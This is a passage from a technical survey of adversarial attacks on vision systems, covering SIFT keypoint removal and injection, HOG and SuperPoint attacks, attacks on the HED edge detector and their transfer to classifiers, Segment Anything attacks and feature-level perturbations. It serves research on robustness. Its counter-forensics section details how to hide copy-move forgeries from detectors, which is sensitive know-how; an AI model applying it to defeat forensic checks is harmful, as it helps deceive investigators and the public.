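SIFT filters the image with differences of Gaussians, as in the model of retinal ganglion cells, at a range of widths. This gives a value D(x, y, σ) for each position and scale. A keypoint must be an extremum, with D either larger or smaller than at all 26 neighbours (eight at the same scale and nine at each adjacent scale). Its contrast |D| must also exceed a threshold, about 0.03 for pixel values between 0 and 1. SIFT also rejects points on straight edges, because their position along the edge is uncertain. It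 compares how sharply D curves in two perpendicular directions and discards the point if one curvature is more than ten times the other.

SIFT assigns each surviving keypoint an orientation, the most common gradient direction around it. It then divides the surrounding area into a 4 × 4 grid and, in each cell, sorts gradient directions relative to that orientation into eight bins and counts them.

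With Lowe's usual spacing of scales, the absolute weights of the difference-of-Gaussians filter add up to about 0.34, whatever the filter's width. Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 can therefore shift the filter's response D by at most about 0.011. This can push a keypoint with a contrast of 0.04 below the contrast test's threshold, but not one with a contrast of 0.05. To remove stronger keypoints, an attacker has to make larger changes or cause the keypoints to fail one of the other tests.

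### Removing keypoints from an image

Hsu, Lu and Pei (2009), in *Secure and Robust SIFT*, attacked the extremum test. Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, set out the method and tried it on a working image search system. It starts from the difference between the keypoint's value and the second extremum nearby:

d = D(x₁, y₁, σ) − D(x₂, y₂, σ)

The attacker adds a small patch to the image that makes d zero, where d is the difference between the filter's response at the keypoint and the most similar response among its neighbors. The keypoint is then no longer a unique extremum. The change at each pixel is proportional to d divided by the filter's weight at that pixel. These weights fall almost to zero near the filter's border, so the changes there are large and easy to see.

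Papers in this field usually measure the damage to an image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical pixel change)

The typical change is the root-mean-square change in pixel value, measured in levels. Changing every pixel by eight levels gives about 30 decibels (dB), and higher decibel values mean less damage.

Do and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from a collection of 100,000. The attack removed 84% of the keypoints at its strongest setting, with a PSNR of 32.4 dB, and 14% at its weakest, with a PSNR of 50.8 dB. The search system still found the original of every attacked photograph. The patches had also created new keypoints, which Hsu and colleagues had not counted, and most of these were so close to the old ones that their descriptors still matched. At the strongest setting, an average image started with 1,034 keypoints, lost 871 and gained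 605, which left 768.

A removal rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of success. In a second paper, *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, Do and colleagues removed keypoints and forged new ones at the same time, and this did hide images from a search of 100,000 photographs. They also designed a less conspicuous patch, which lowers the contrast below SIFT's threshold with the least possible change to the image. If the filter has weights G and the attacker needs to reduce D by δ, the patch with the smallest total squared change is

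ε = −δ · G / ΣG²

where the sum runs over all pixels under the filter. This puts the largest changes where the filter has its largest weights, whereas the patch of Hsu and colleagues does the opposite. Cheng, Li and Zhou (2015), in *Sift keypoint removal via convex relaxation*, later treated removal as an optimisation problem too and reported no serious distortion.

An attacker can also leave a keypoint in place and change its orientation. Because SIFT measures the descriptor relative to that orientation, changing it alters the whole descriptor. In *Enlarging hacker's toolbox*, Do and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish patches with different orientations, then used it to work out what to add to a patch to change its orientation. According to Doërr, in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, a 90-degree change does the most damage.

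### Hiding a copied region

A copy-move forgery pastes one part of a photograph over another, for instance to cover a person or duplicate a building. A common detector looks for SIFT keypoints that match other keypoints in the same image. It accepts a match when the distance to the nearest descriptor is less than 0.6 times the distance to the second nearest. It reports a forgery when at least four matches link two regions, so the forger only has to reduce those matches to three.

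Irene Amerini, Mauro Barni, Roberto Caldelli and Andrea Costanzo published two attacks on this detector in 2013. The first, in *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*, sorts keypoints by the brightness histogram of their surroundings. It first blurs the area around every keypoint slightly. For each keypoint that remains, it applies the minimum-distortion patch if the histogram has two peaks, which usually indicates an edge. Otherwise, it blends in a similar-looking, keypoint-free piece of another photograph. The attack then searches for keypoints again and repeats the process, which also targets any new keypoints it has created.

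On one photograph, the combined attack removed 98% of the keypoints, with an average PSNR of 37.8 dB in the altered patches. The minimum-distortion patch alone removed 94% at 25.6 dB, and blending alone removed 91% at 35.1 dB. In a larger test limited to fine-scale keypoints, the combined attack removed more than 90% of them from 86% of 1,338 photographs.

Amerini and colleagues designed a keypoint-removal attack against one implementation of SIFT, where it removed 92% of keypoints on average. It removed only 9.5% in a different implementation, which often places its keypoints elsewhere. When they attacked the keypoints of both implementations together, removal in the second rose to 77%. Like attacks on neural networks, attacks on hand-designed extractors can therefore transfer poorly, even between two implementations of the same published algorithm.

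A textured area without keypoints looks suspicious, so the second paper, *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013), adds fake keypoints after removing the real ones. The fakes should look plausible without matching the originals. Of the five methods tested, Gaussian blurring had the highest average injection rate, 27.9%. Although a light blur removes keypoints, a wider one can create them. A method that smooths around edges while preserving them came second with 23.4%, and Amerini and colleagues used it on two forged photographs. In the one with a duplicated statue, removal left only two matches between the copies. Injection raised the number to three, but the detector required four.

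Investigators can look for signs that an attacker has removed or injected keypoints. *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* describes three detectors that search textured regions for missing or oddly distributed keypoints.

### Fixed descriptors with a trained classifier

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is similar to a SIFT descriptor but describes an entire image. It divides the image into small cells, sums the gradient strengths in each range of directions within each cell, and usually normalises these totals over blocks of neighbouring cells. A conventional classifier, such as a support vector machine, then learns to label images from the totals. One might expect such coarse bins to absorb small perturbations.

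*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attacks computed on VGG16, a convolutional network, transfer to HOG classifiers. FGSM and PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10 images reduced the classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. Most tests used an epsilon of 4/255, and one setting used 8/255. FGSM did more damage than PGD to every classical classifier, perhaps because PGD's many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to VGG16.

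The size of these drops is hard to interpret because Hsain and colleagues trained the classifiers on the clean versions of the images they later attacked. A classifier that has partly memorised its training images can lose accuracy under any change, including random noise. The classifiers were also weak, with cross-validated accuracies between 23% and 41%. The experiment shows that binning fails to filter out perturbations aimed at a neural network, but it probably overstates the harm to a classifier working on new images.

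An attacker who knows the HOG classifier could target it directly, but its hard decisions make PGD difficult to use. With six orientation bins of 30 degrees each, image gradients at 29 and 31 degrees fall into different bins. Away from a boundary, a small rotation doesn't change the bin, so the derivative of the bin choice is zero. The edge threshold of 4.5 causes the same problem. Gradient magnitudes of 5 and 4.6 both count as edges, so the detector's output gives PGD no signal that lowering the magnitude helps.

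As in other adaptive attacks, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation, such as 1/(1 + exp(−(g − 4.5)/0.5)), where g is the gradient. This gives 0.73 at a gradient of 5 and 0.55 at 4.6, so the attack has a slope to follow. *ReFineR* (2026), a method for aligning photographs with three-dimensional point clouds, does something similar for HOG:

Fᵢ = Σₚ Gₚ · f(Θₚ, mᵢ)

Here Gₚ and Θₚ are the strength and direction of the gradient at pixel p, and f is a bell curve centred on mᵢ, the middle of bin i. Each pixel contributes to several bins, and its contributions change smoothly as the gradient's direction changes. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) had already rebuilt HOG and a form of SIFT as convolutional networks, with approximate binning, and *See the Difference* (2015) differentiated HOG without approximating it. None of the three papers was about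 attacks, but their methods provide the gradients that a white-box attack needs.

Some researchers still use hand-designed features to defend networks. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) combines a network with SIFT keypoints, on the grounds that SIFT descriptors change less than network activations under small perturbations. This may hold when the attacker targets only the network. But the paper illustrates the stability of keypoints with Gaussian noise, which is little evidence of how they would hold up under an attack on SIFT itself.

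### From false matches to lost cameras

*A survey on Kornia* (2020) demonstrates a direct attack on matching. Kornia is a software library that reimplements classical vision algorithms so that programs can compute gradients through them. The attack starts with two unrelated photographs and a chosen geometric mapping between them, and alters both until their keypoints match under that mapping. It minimises

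L = L_loc + α · L_desc + β · L_reg

The first term moves keypoints to positions that agree with the mapping. The second pulls the descriptors of each intended pair together and pushes away the closest wrong match. The third limits the change to the photographs. The false matches survived RANSAC, a standard check that keeps only matches consistent with a single mapping. The changes were slightly visible, but hiding them was not a goal of the demonstration.

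Learned keypoint detectors have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) attacked SuperPoint, a convolutional network that finds and describes keypoints. They placed two patterned patches in a scene, shaped so that one patch looks from the second viewpoint like the other looks from the first. A program then used the keypoints matched between the two views to estimate how the view had changed, and they scored the estimate by how many image corners it placed within three pixels of their true position.

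| Patches | SuperPoint | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 59% |
| Chessboard | 39% | 54% |
| Chessboard optimised against SuperPoint | 33% | 55% |

The plain chessboard patch, which needs no gradients, did more damage than patches optimised from other starting images. Chessboard patches half as wide had almost no effect, and patches twice as wide reduced SuperPoint's score to 13%.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how feature-extraction errors affect simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which lets a robot build a map while tracking its own position. They computed FGSM perturbations on an unrelated image classifier and applied them to a system that combined a learned keypoint detector with a conventional tracking program. In one video, the system tracked every frame at an epsilon of 0.005 (about 1/255) but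 lost 76% of frames at 0.05 (about 13/255). In another, it lost none at 0.05 and 39% at 0.10. In a third, it never lost track, even at 0.30, though its average position error grew from 2 to 14 centimetres.

Some results were erratic. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the objects in one video, the system lost 92% of frames at an epsilon of 0.005 but none at 0.05. Some of the failures probably come from the tracker's sensitivity to any small difference in its input rather than the perturbation's particular direction.

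## Attacks on neural edge detectors and their effect on recognition

An attacker can use a neural edge detector's gradients directly, without the smooth approximations that hand-designed detectors require. In the main study of such attacks, Cosgrove and Yuille altered photographs until a neural edge detector failed, and found that networks that classify or segment images also failed on photographs altered in the same way. Some of the study's results, as well as later work, fit poorly with the intuitive explanation that these networks fail because recognition depends on edges and the attack obscures them.

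### How HED finds edges

The target was holistically-nested edge detection (HED), a network that Xie and Tu (2015) introduced in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*. It estimates the probability that an edge passes through each pixel of a photograph. Canny's detector marks any sharp enough change in brightness, including the stripes on a zebra, but Xie and Tu wanted HED to find the boundaries that people would draw. They therefore trained it on BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs in which several people had traced boundaries by hand. In training, a pixel counted as an edge only if at least three people had marked it.

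HED is built on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier whose convolutional layers form five stages. Xie and Tu removed the classification layers and added a side output to the end of each stage that produces an edge map. The receptive fields of the five side outputs are 5, 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide. HED enlarges the coarser maps to full size, adds up all five with learned weights to get a fused map, and averages the fused map with the side outputs. Xie and Tu started the convolutional layers from VGG16's ImageNet weights and fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps at a very low learning rate.

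The usual measure of an edge map is the F-score:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of marked pixels that lie within a few pixels of a human-drawn boundary. Recall, R, is the share of the human-drawn boundary that the detector finds. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of two thirds give an F-score of 0.73. Before scoring, non-maximum suppression thins the edge map to lines, and the scoring program picks the single probability threshold that works best across all the test images.

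HED scored 0.782, compared with 0.80 for people and 0.600 for Canny's detector. Its third and fourth side outputs each scored about 0.74 on their own. The first side output, which uses only 5-pixel patches, scored 0.595, almost the same as Canny's detector.

### Four attacks on the edge map

For each side output m, Cosgrove and Yuille used the loss

ℓₘ = −½ Σ log ŷᵢ − ½ Σ log(1 − ŷᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the edge probability at pixel i. The first sum runs over pixels that should be edges and the second over pixels that should not. The total loss adds up the losses for the five side outputs and the fused map.

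HED's training loss has the same form but different weights. About 90% of pixels in a typical photograph are not edges, so Xie and Tu weighted each class by the other's share, roughly 0.9 for edges and 0.1 for non-edges. An attacker who wants edges everywhere cannot use this rule, because with no non-edge pixels in the target, the weight on edges becomes zero and the whole loss vanishes. Equal weights avoid the problem but make real edges harder to remove, because edge pixels are few. Cosgrove and Yuille partly made up for this by thickening the human-drawn boundaries before using them in an attack.

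The attacks are iterated versions of FGSM with momentum, which means that each step also carries over part of the previous steps' direction:

g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Each pixel value then moves by a step α in the direction of the sign of g, with the same clipping as in PGD.

The settings were μ = 0.5, a step α of two brightness levels, 10 steps and, in most tests, an epsilon of 16/255.

The untargeted attack raises the loss on the true edge map, while the other three lower the loss on a false one. The suppression attack uses a false map with no edges, the activation attack uses one with an edge at every pixel, and the inverse-target attack uses the true map with edges and non-edges swapped. An attacker can also use any other pattern as the false map. In one example at epsilon 8/255, Cosgrove and Yuille made HED return a contrived pattern, and the same perturbation changed VGG16's label for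 the photograph from "bighorn sheep" to "Indian elephant".

### Damage to the edges

On the 200 test photographs of BSDS500, the F-scores were:

| Epsilon (of 255) | Untargeted | Suppression | Activation | Inverse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.588 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.332 |
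| 16 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.312 |

The untargeted and inverse-target attacks both push HED's output away from the true edge map, but at epsilon 16 the untargeted attack leaves an F-score of 0.545 and the inverse-target attack leaves 0.312. The gradients probably explain much of the gap. Suppose HED gives a real edge pixel a probability of 0.99. In the untargeted attack, the gradient for this pixel is proportional to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and it grows only once HED already gets the pixel wrong. In the inverse-target attack, the gradient is proportional to 0.99 and shrinks as the pixel flips. The untargeted attack therefore uses most of its perturbation budget on pixels that HED already gets wrong.

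Suppression and activation attacks look weak partly because of how the F-score works. If an attack halved every probability, the score would not change, because halving the threshold would give the same edges. Thinning also removes much of the haze that an activation attack creates around real edges. Cosgrove and Yuille found that HED's raw output changed more than these scores suggest.

Clear, high-contrast edges mostly survived the attacks. In a photograph of a buffalo, HED still detected the animal's dark leg but missed the line between the mountain and the sky, which it can detect only by using the wider scene. Cosgrove and Yuille also checked whether the attacks merely shifted edges by a few pixels, which would raise the loss without doing real harm. Such a shift would make edge probability peak at some distance from the true boundary, but they found no such peak.

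At epsilon 16 a person can see some of the perturbations. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images, fell to between 0.68 and 0.76. The average size of the Laplacian, a rough measure of fine brightness variation, rose under every attack, and it rose most under suppression, from 37.2 to 50.6. The suppression attack therefore lowered HED's probabilities by adding fine clutter, not by smoothing out the photograph's edges, which stayed largely where they were.

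Cosgrove and Yuille also attacked one side output of HED at a time. They concluded that the deeper parts of the network, with their wider receptive fields, are the most vulnerable and that attacking the first side output is least effective. Their published F-scores conflict with this, since the score was lower after an attack on the first side output (0.32) than after an attack on the fourth or fifth (0.37). All of these scores are so low that the order probably means little.

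### Classifiers and segmentation networks

Cosgrove and Yuille next computed edge attacks on ImageNet's validation photographs and gave the results to ordinary classifiers. ImageNet has no human-drawn boundaries, so HED's own output served as the true map. These are the classifiers' accuracies in per cent at epsilon 16:

| Classifier | No attack | Untargeted | Inverse target | Activation | Activation, pixels shuffled |
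|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 36.7 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 64.3 |
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 71.4 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 53.4 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 74.9 |

Randomly resizing the image during the activation attack made the attack slightly stronger, and accuracy fell to 14.3% for VGG16 and 35.0% for ResNet50. These are large losses for an attack that uses neither the classifier nor the image's label.

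The last column is a control from an earlier paper on segmentation and detection. Cosgrove and Yuille randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which keeps every change the same size but destroys the pattern. ResNet50 then lost about four points instead of 38, so the amount of noise alone does not explain the damage. But shuffling removes all spatial structure, including structure unrelated to edges. A stricter control would keep the perturbation's texture but stop it from lining up with the photograph's edges, for instance by using a perturbation computed for a different image.

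The attack harmed segmentation less than classification. DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns each pixel to a type of object, had a mean intersection over union of 0.822 on clean images. This measure is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object types. The score fell to 0.553 under the activation attack and to 0.775 with shuffled pixels. In one typical attacked image, the network still found many of the objects but missed a sofa. Random resizing, which had slightly strengthened the attack on classifiers, weakened it here, and the score fell only to 0.603.

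Cosgrove and Yuille also ran the same momentum attack on the classifiers directly. Attacking VGG16 cut VGG16's accuracy to 2.3% but left ResNet50 at 71.4%, the same as with the shuffled edge perturbation. The edge attack looks remarkably transferable by this comparison, which may overstate its advantage. When Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum attack in 2018, perturbations computed on one ImageNet network fooled other normally trained networks on very roughly 35% to 50% of images, at the same epsilon and number of steps.

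Perturbations aimed at a ResNet18 classifier had no effect on HED's F-score, and Cosgrove and Yuille inferred that attacks transfer only from edge detectors to classifiers. But their classifier attacks barely transferred to other classifiers either, so the failure against HED is not strong evidence of an asymmetry. Direct attacks of this kind reduced the accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet34 to almost zero. If ResNet18 was as easy to fool, recognition can collapse on an image whose edges HED still detects normally.

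### Texture and shape

ImageNet classifiers often rely on texture where people would rely on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2018 and built a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, to counter it. They re-rendered each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the local texture but keeps the overall shapes. Cosgrove and Yuille compared a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet alone with one trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet.

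| Attack | ImageNet only | ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Untargeted | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Suppression | 45.5% | 51.8% |
| Activation, with random resizing | 35.0% | 48.8% |

The network trained on both sets did 14 points better under activation and 6 points better under suppression, but 5 points worse under the untargeted attack. Cosgrove and Yuille suggested that activation and suppression mainly disturb texture, while the untargeted attack does more harm to shape. That is plausible for activation, since an attacker who wants edges at every pixel has to fill smooth areas with fine detail. It also counts against the idea that recognition fails because the edges are gone. If the activation attack had destroyed the outlines of objects, a network that depends more on shape should have done worse under it.

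The comparison involves one network of each kind. Cosgrove and Yuille note that training on repainted images not only changes the balance between texture and shape but also makes networks more robust to plain noise and changes in contrast. This added robustness could account for some of the 14 points.

### Whether broken edges cause the errors

The damage an attack does to an edge map is a poor guide to how much it harms recognition, which is evidence against the idea that classifiers fail because their edges are broken. At epsilon 16, the inverse-target attack reduced HED's F-score to 0.312 and the activation attack reduced it to 0.580, but both lowered ResNet50's accuracy by between 38 and 39 points. The suppression attack left HED with almost the same F-score as activation, 0.573, but lowered accuracy by only 30 points. Even if broken edges did cause the failures, the match might not be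 exact, because the F-scores and accuracies come from different photographs and thinning hides some of the change in HED's output.

Another explanation is that HED and VGG16 share features. HED's layers are lightly adjusted VGG16 layers, so an attack on HED is close to an attack on VGG16's internal features. VGG16 also lost the most accuracy of any classifier in the test. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) had already reported strong transfer between closely related networks. Perturbations computed on one object detector cut the average precision of another, which had the same architecture but different training data, from 58.7% to 13.1%.

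ResNet50 has a different architecture from HED and shares none of its weights, so inherited weights cannot explain its 40-point drop. But both networks learned from ImageNet and may well have learned similar features. The edge loss also covers tens of thousands of pixels at five depths, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one label. A perturbation that disrupts features across the image and throughout the network is more likely to disrupt a second network too, whether or not those features relate to edges.

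The results for single side outputs fit this account. Activation attacks on the first side output, whose 5-pixel receptive fields make it the closest in HED to a classical edge detector, transferred worst, leaving VGG16 at 39.0% and ResNet50 at 52.3%. Attacks on the third side output left them at 17.4% and 38.9%. The third was the best single target for every classifier except ResNet34, for which the fourth was better by 0.2 points. With receptive fields 40 pixels wide, the third stage can respond to textures and pieces of contour as well as simple edges. Disturbing the shallowest edges does matter, since attacking them alone lowered ResNet50 by 23 points. An attack on the third stage may also disturb the first two, because every signal to the third passes through them.

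In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) ran a more direct test, using a classifier whose only input was HED's edge maps. It was 79.3% accurate on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. When Borji attacked HED and the classifier together at epsilon 8/255, accuracy fell to 5.2% under FGSM and to 0.3% under five steps of PGD.

Borji also ran the same attacked photographs through Canny's detector and gave the resulting edges to a classifier trained on Canny edges, which still classified about 54% of the photographs correctly. Most of the useful edges were therefore still in the photographs, and HED had failed to detect them properly. The attack did not target Canny's detector, so this result does not show that the detector is robust. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (2021) reports that classifiers that use edge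 maps remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks whether the edges came from Canny's detector or from RCF, a neural detector much like HED.

An attacker can also disturb edges without using an edge network. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) start from the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that measures how fast brightness changes at each pixel. Their simplest attack adds a photograph's Sobel edges to the photograph or subtracts them. In a stronger version, they learn the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter, apply it to the photograph, and add the result back. Filters of this size changed the predicted label for 30% to 80% of images, depending on the network, and a filter learned on one network worked well on others. However, the changes can be larger than a perturbation limit of epsilon 16/255 would allow, since Warnecke and Rieck accept a peak signal-to-noise ratio as low as about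 20 dB, and a perturbation within that limit always stays above 24 dB.

One of the learned filters has a weight of −1 at its centre, about 0.8 directly above, below and to each side, and about −0.53 at the four corners. It resembles the filter in Marr and Hildreth's edge detector, but it responds weakly to edges. Although the idea behind the training was to disturb edges, this filter mostly exaggerates the finest texture. Its strongest response at a straight vertical edge between brightness 0 and 1 is about 0.35, while its response to a checkerboard of single pixels with the same two values reaches about 3.2, nine times as much.

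### Newer boundary detectors and Segment Anything

Edge detectors newer than HED use transformers and diffusion models, but no published work appears to measure how much attacks on these detectors harm recognition. Some robustness tests of later detectors use random noise instead of attacks. For example, in *The Robustness of the Edge Detection on Noisy Natural Images with HED and PiDiNet Networks*, Polyakova and Khyrenko added white Gaussian noise to photographs to test HED and PiDiNet, a newer convolutional detector.

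Attackers have paid far more attention to Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask, the region the object covers. A large image encoder turns the photograph into features, and a small decoder turns the features and the click or box into the mask. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attack-SAM* that an attacker can remove the mask or replace it with any other, much as Cosgrove and Yuille had erased edges and drawn false ones.

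Later attacks require less knowledge of the target. According to *DarkSAM* (2024), a single perturbation that works on many photographs also transfers between larger and smaller versions of the model. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) reports that its attack transfers to several variants and sharply reduces mask quality in one of them at epsilon 8/255, though the lightweight MobileSAM is more resistant. These experiments measure harm to segmentation itself.

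Two studies also measured harm to other systems built on Segment Anything. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) used only the public encoder. They changed each image to move its features as far as possible from their original values, with an epsilon of 10/255. A model that outlines organs in CT scans had a Dice score of 81.9 on clean scans, where 100 is a perfect match between predicted and true regions. An ordinary momentum attack lowered the score to 40.8, and the attack by Xia and colleagues lowered it to 5.2.

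Adapting the encoder to medical scans changes its gradients, so a perturbation fitted too closely to the public version works less well against the adapted one. Xia and colleagues added random noise to the attack's loss to imitate such changes. This step produced most of the improvement and by itself lowered the Dice score to 6.3. It made little difference against a model that finds camouflaged animals. Photographs of these animals resemble the ones Segment Anything was trained on, and the ordinary attack already transferred well.

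Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to other tasks in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. They searched for a region of harmful perturbations and drew one from it at random, instead of searching for one perturbation per image. At the same epsilon, the share of the road network found by a model that maps roads in satellite images fell from 67.9% to 20.0%. The average precision of a system that segments objects named in a text prompt fell from 51.3% to 28.9%.

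Every model attacked in these two studies contains an encoder derived from Segment Anything, so the studies are closer to the case of HED and VGG16 than to that of HED and ResNet50. Unlike the HED experiments, they also allow a comparison between attacks on finished masks and attacks on features. Qin and colleagues included Zhang and colleagues' earlier attack, which targets the finished masks, and it transferred worst of all the attacks they tried. The road model still found 47.1% of the road network under this attack. Qin and colleagues think that an attack on the whole model fits that model too closely. The attacks that did the most damage to other systems targeted only the features those systems had inherited, without computing an outline.

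## Attacks that target a network's internal features

An ordinary PGD attack computes its loss from the class scores, so it changes hidden features only as far as is necessary to change the label. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, made this visible by reconstructing images from the output of a hidden layer. For an image that PGD had pushed into the wrong class, the reconstruction still looked much like the one from the clean image. An attacker who wants to do more than flip a label, or to harm another network with similar features, can put the hidden layer into the loss, as Cosgrove and Yuille did with HED's side outputs. If h is the network up to the chosen layer, the attacker solves

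maximise D(h(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacks below differ in D, the measure of damage, and in how deep the chosen layer is.

### Matching another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a source image until its hidden features resembled those of an unrelated guide image, x_g:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

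Sabour and colleagues altered a source image so that its features at a chosen layer resembled those of a guide image. They mainly attacked Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, usually at FC7, the last layer before the class scores. Although the loss contains no labels, at epsilon 10/255 the network assigned 95 of 100 attacked images to the guide's class and none to the source's class. When they tried the images on other networks, an average of 54% were misclassified, though usually not as the guide's class.

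Early features were much harder to match than later ones. Sabour and colleagues divided the distance between the attacked image's features and the guide's by the distance before the attack, so 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. At epsilon 10/255, the ratio was 0.12 for FC7 but 0.66 for the second convolutional layer, where it fell only to 0.45 at 25/255. A unit in that layer depends on a small patch of pixels, and epsilon limits how much those pixels can change to resemble the guide's.

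Sabour and colleagues also attacked networks with random weights. The FC7 ratio reached 0.12 or 0.26 at epsilon 10/255, depending on how they drew the weights, so a close match does not depend on training. When they replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the ratio never fell below 0.8. The attack on deep layers therefore relies on the network's nonlinearity.

Another measure is the number of active units an attacked image shares with its clean version, as a percentage of the units active in either. For the feature-matching attack, this overlap was 78% in the first convolutional layer and 12% in FC7. For an older attack designed only to change the label, it was 94% and 39% in the same layers. The older attack minimizes the perturbation needed to succeed, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

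### Disrupting and flattening features

Ganeshan and colleagues' feature disruptive attack needs no guide image. At each position in a feature map, it compares each channel's clean activation with the average over channels. It treats activations above the average as support for the current prediction and tries to weaken them, while strengthening the rest:

maximise Σ over layers [ log ‖activations that were below average‖ − log ‖activations that were above average‖ ]

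The clean image determines which group each activation belongs to, but the norms use the attacked image's activations. Suppose four channels have clean activations 0, 1, 5 and 6, with an average of 3. The expression for this position is log(1/7.8), or about −2.1. If the attack changes the activations to 4, 4, 1 and 2, the value rises to about 0.9 because the attack has weakened the features that described the object and strengthened others that had little to do with it.

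On ResNet-152 at epsilon 4/255, five steps of PGD changed the label of 99.5% of images, and the disruptive attack changed 97.7%. The disruptive attack's new labels had ranked much lower on the clean images, at about 413th of the 1,000 classes on average, compared with about 21st for PGD's. When PGD instead targeted the least likely class, it changed only 88% of labels, and the original label stayed near the top of the ranking.

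The damage also carried over to another task. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 classifier and gave the altered images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning program that uses a fine-tuned copy of that classifier. The captions scored 103.2 on clean images under CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Three attacks on the class scores lowered this to between 47 and 49, and the disruptive attack lowered it to 4.9. Captions for pure noise scored 2.8. The disruptive attack is not always stronger than PGD against a classifier itself. At epsilon 8/255, it changed one adversarially trained network's label on 80.0% of images, while PGD with a loss based on score differences changed the label on 87.2%.

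Dispersion reduction, which Yantao Lu and colleagues published in 2020, flattens a feature map instead:

minimise standard deviation of h(x + δ)

Two feature maps, one with values 0, 0, 8 and 8 and the other with values 3, 4, 4 and 5, have the same average, but the first has a standard deviation of 4 and the second about 0.7. The second map gives later layers much less information about where anything is. The attack's loss uses neither a label nor the task's output, so the same attack applies to classification, detection and segmentation.

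Another approach starts from an adversarial image that already exists. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take such an image x′ and search for a new perturbation that moves a hidden layer further in roughly the same direction:

maximise (h(x + δ) − h(x)) · (h(x′) − h(x))

If the first attack moved two features by (3, 1), repeating that movement scores 10. Moving them by (6, 0) scores 18, while an equally large movement of (0, 6) scores only 6. The attack can therefore score higher by disturbing the features more, even if it follows the original direction less closely. Epsilon limits the size of the image perturbation, but two equally large perturbations can disturb a hidden layer by very different amounts. A second version of the loss weights size and direction separately, and works slightly better after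 tuning for each network.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 as the surrogate. The momentum attack reduced the accuracy of a different network, DenseNet121, to 35.1%, and refining the attack reduced it further to 30.4%. On ImageNet, with an epsilon of about 15/255 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, an attack with random resizing reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 50.2%, and the refined version reduced it to 26.7%. In both comparisons, the original attack ran for 20 steps, and the refined version ran for 10 steps of the original attack followed by 10 steps of refinement.

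### One perturbation for every image

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation can make a network misclassify most natural images. Their method goes through a set of images, finds the smallest extra change that pushes each one across a class boundary, and adds that change to the perturbation built so far. The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, here the share of images whose predicted label changes.

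Fast Feature Fool, which Konda Reddy Mopuri and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not even need images. The attacker feeds the perturbation into the network alone and raises the activations it causes:

maximise Σᵢ log(mean of lᵢ(δ))

where lᵢ is the output of layer i. Because of the logarithm, doubling a layer's average activation counts equally in every layer, so layers with large values do not dominate the sum. The perturbation then contains patterns that excite edge and texture detectors as well as later units, whatever image lies underneath. A successor from 2018 replaces the mean with the ℓ2 norm, which gives more weight to strong activations. It can also add random noise with a realistic range of brightness, so that the layers operate closer to their normal state.

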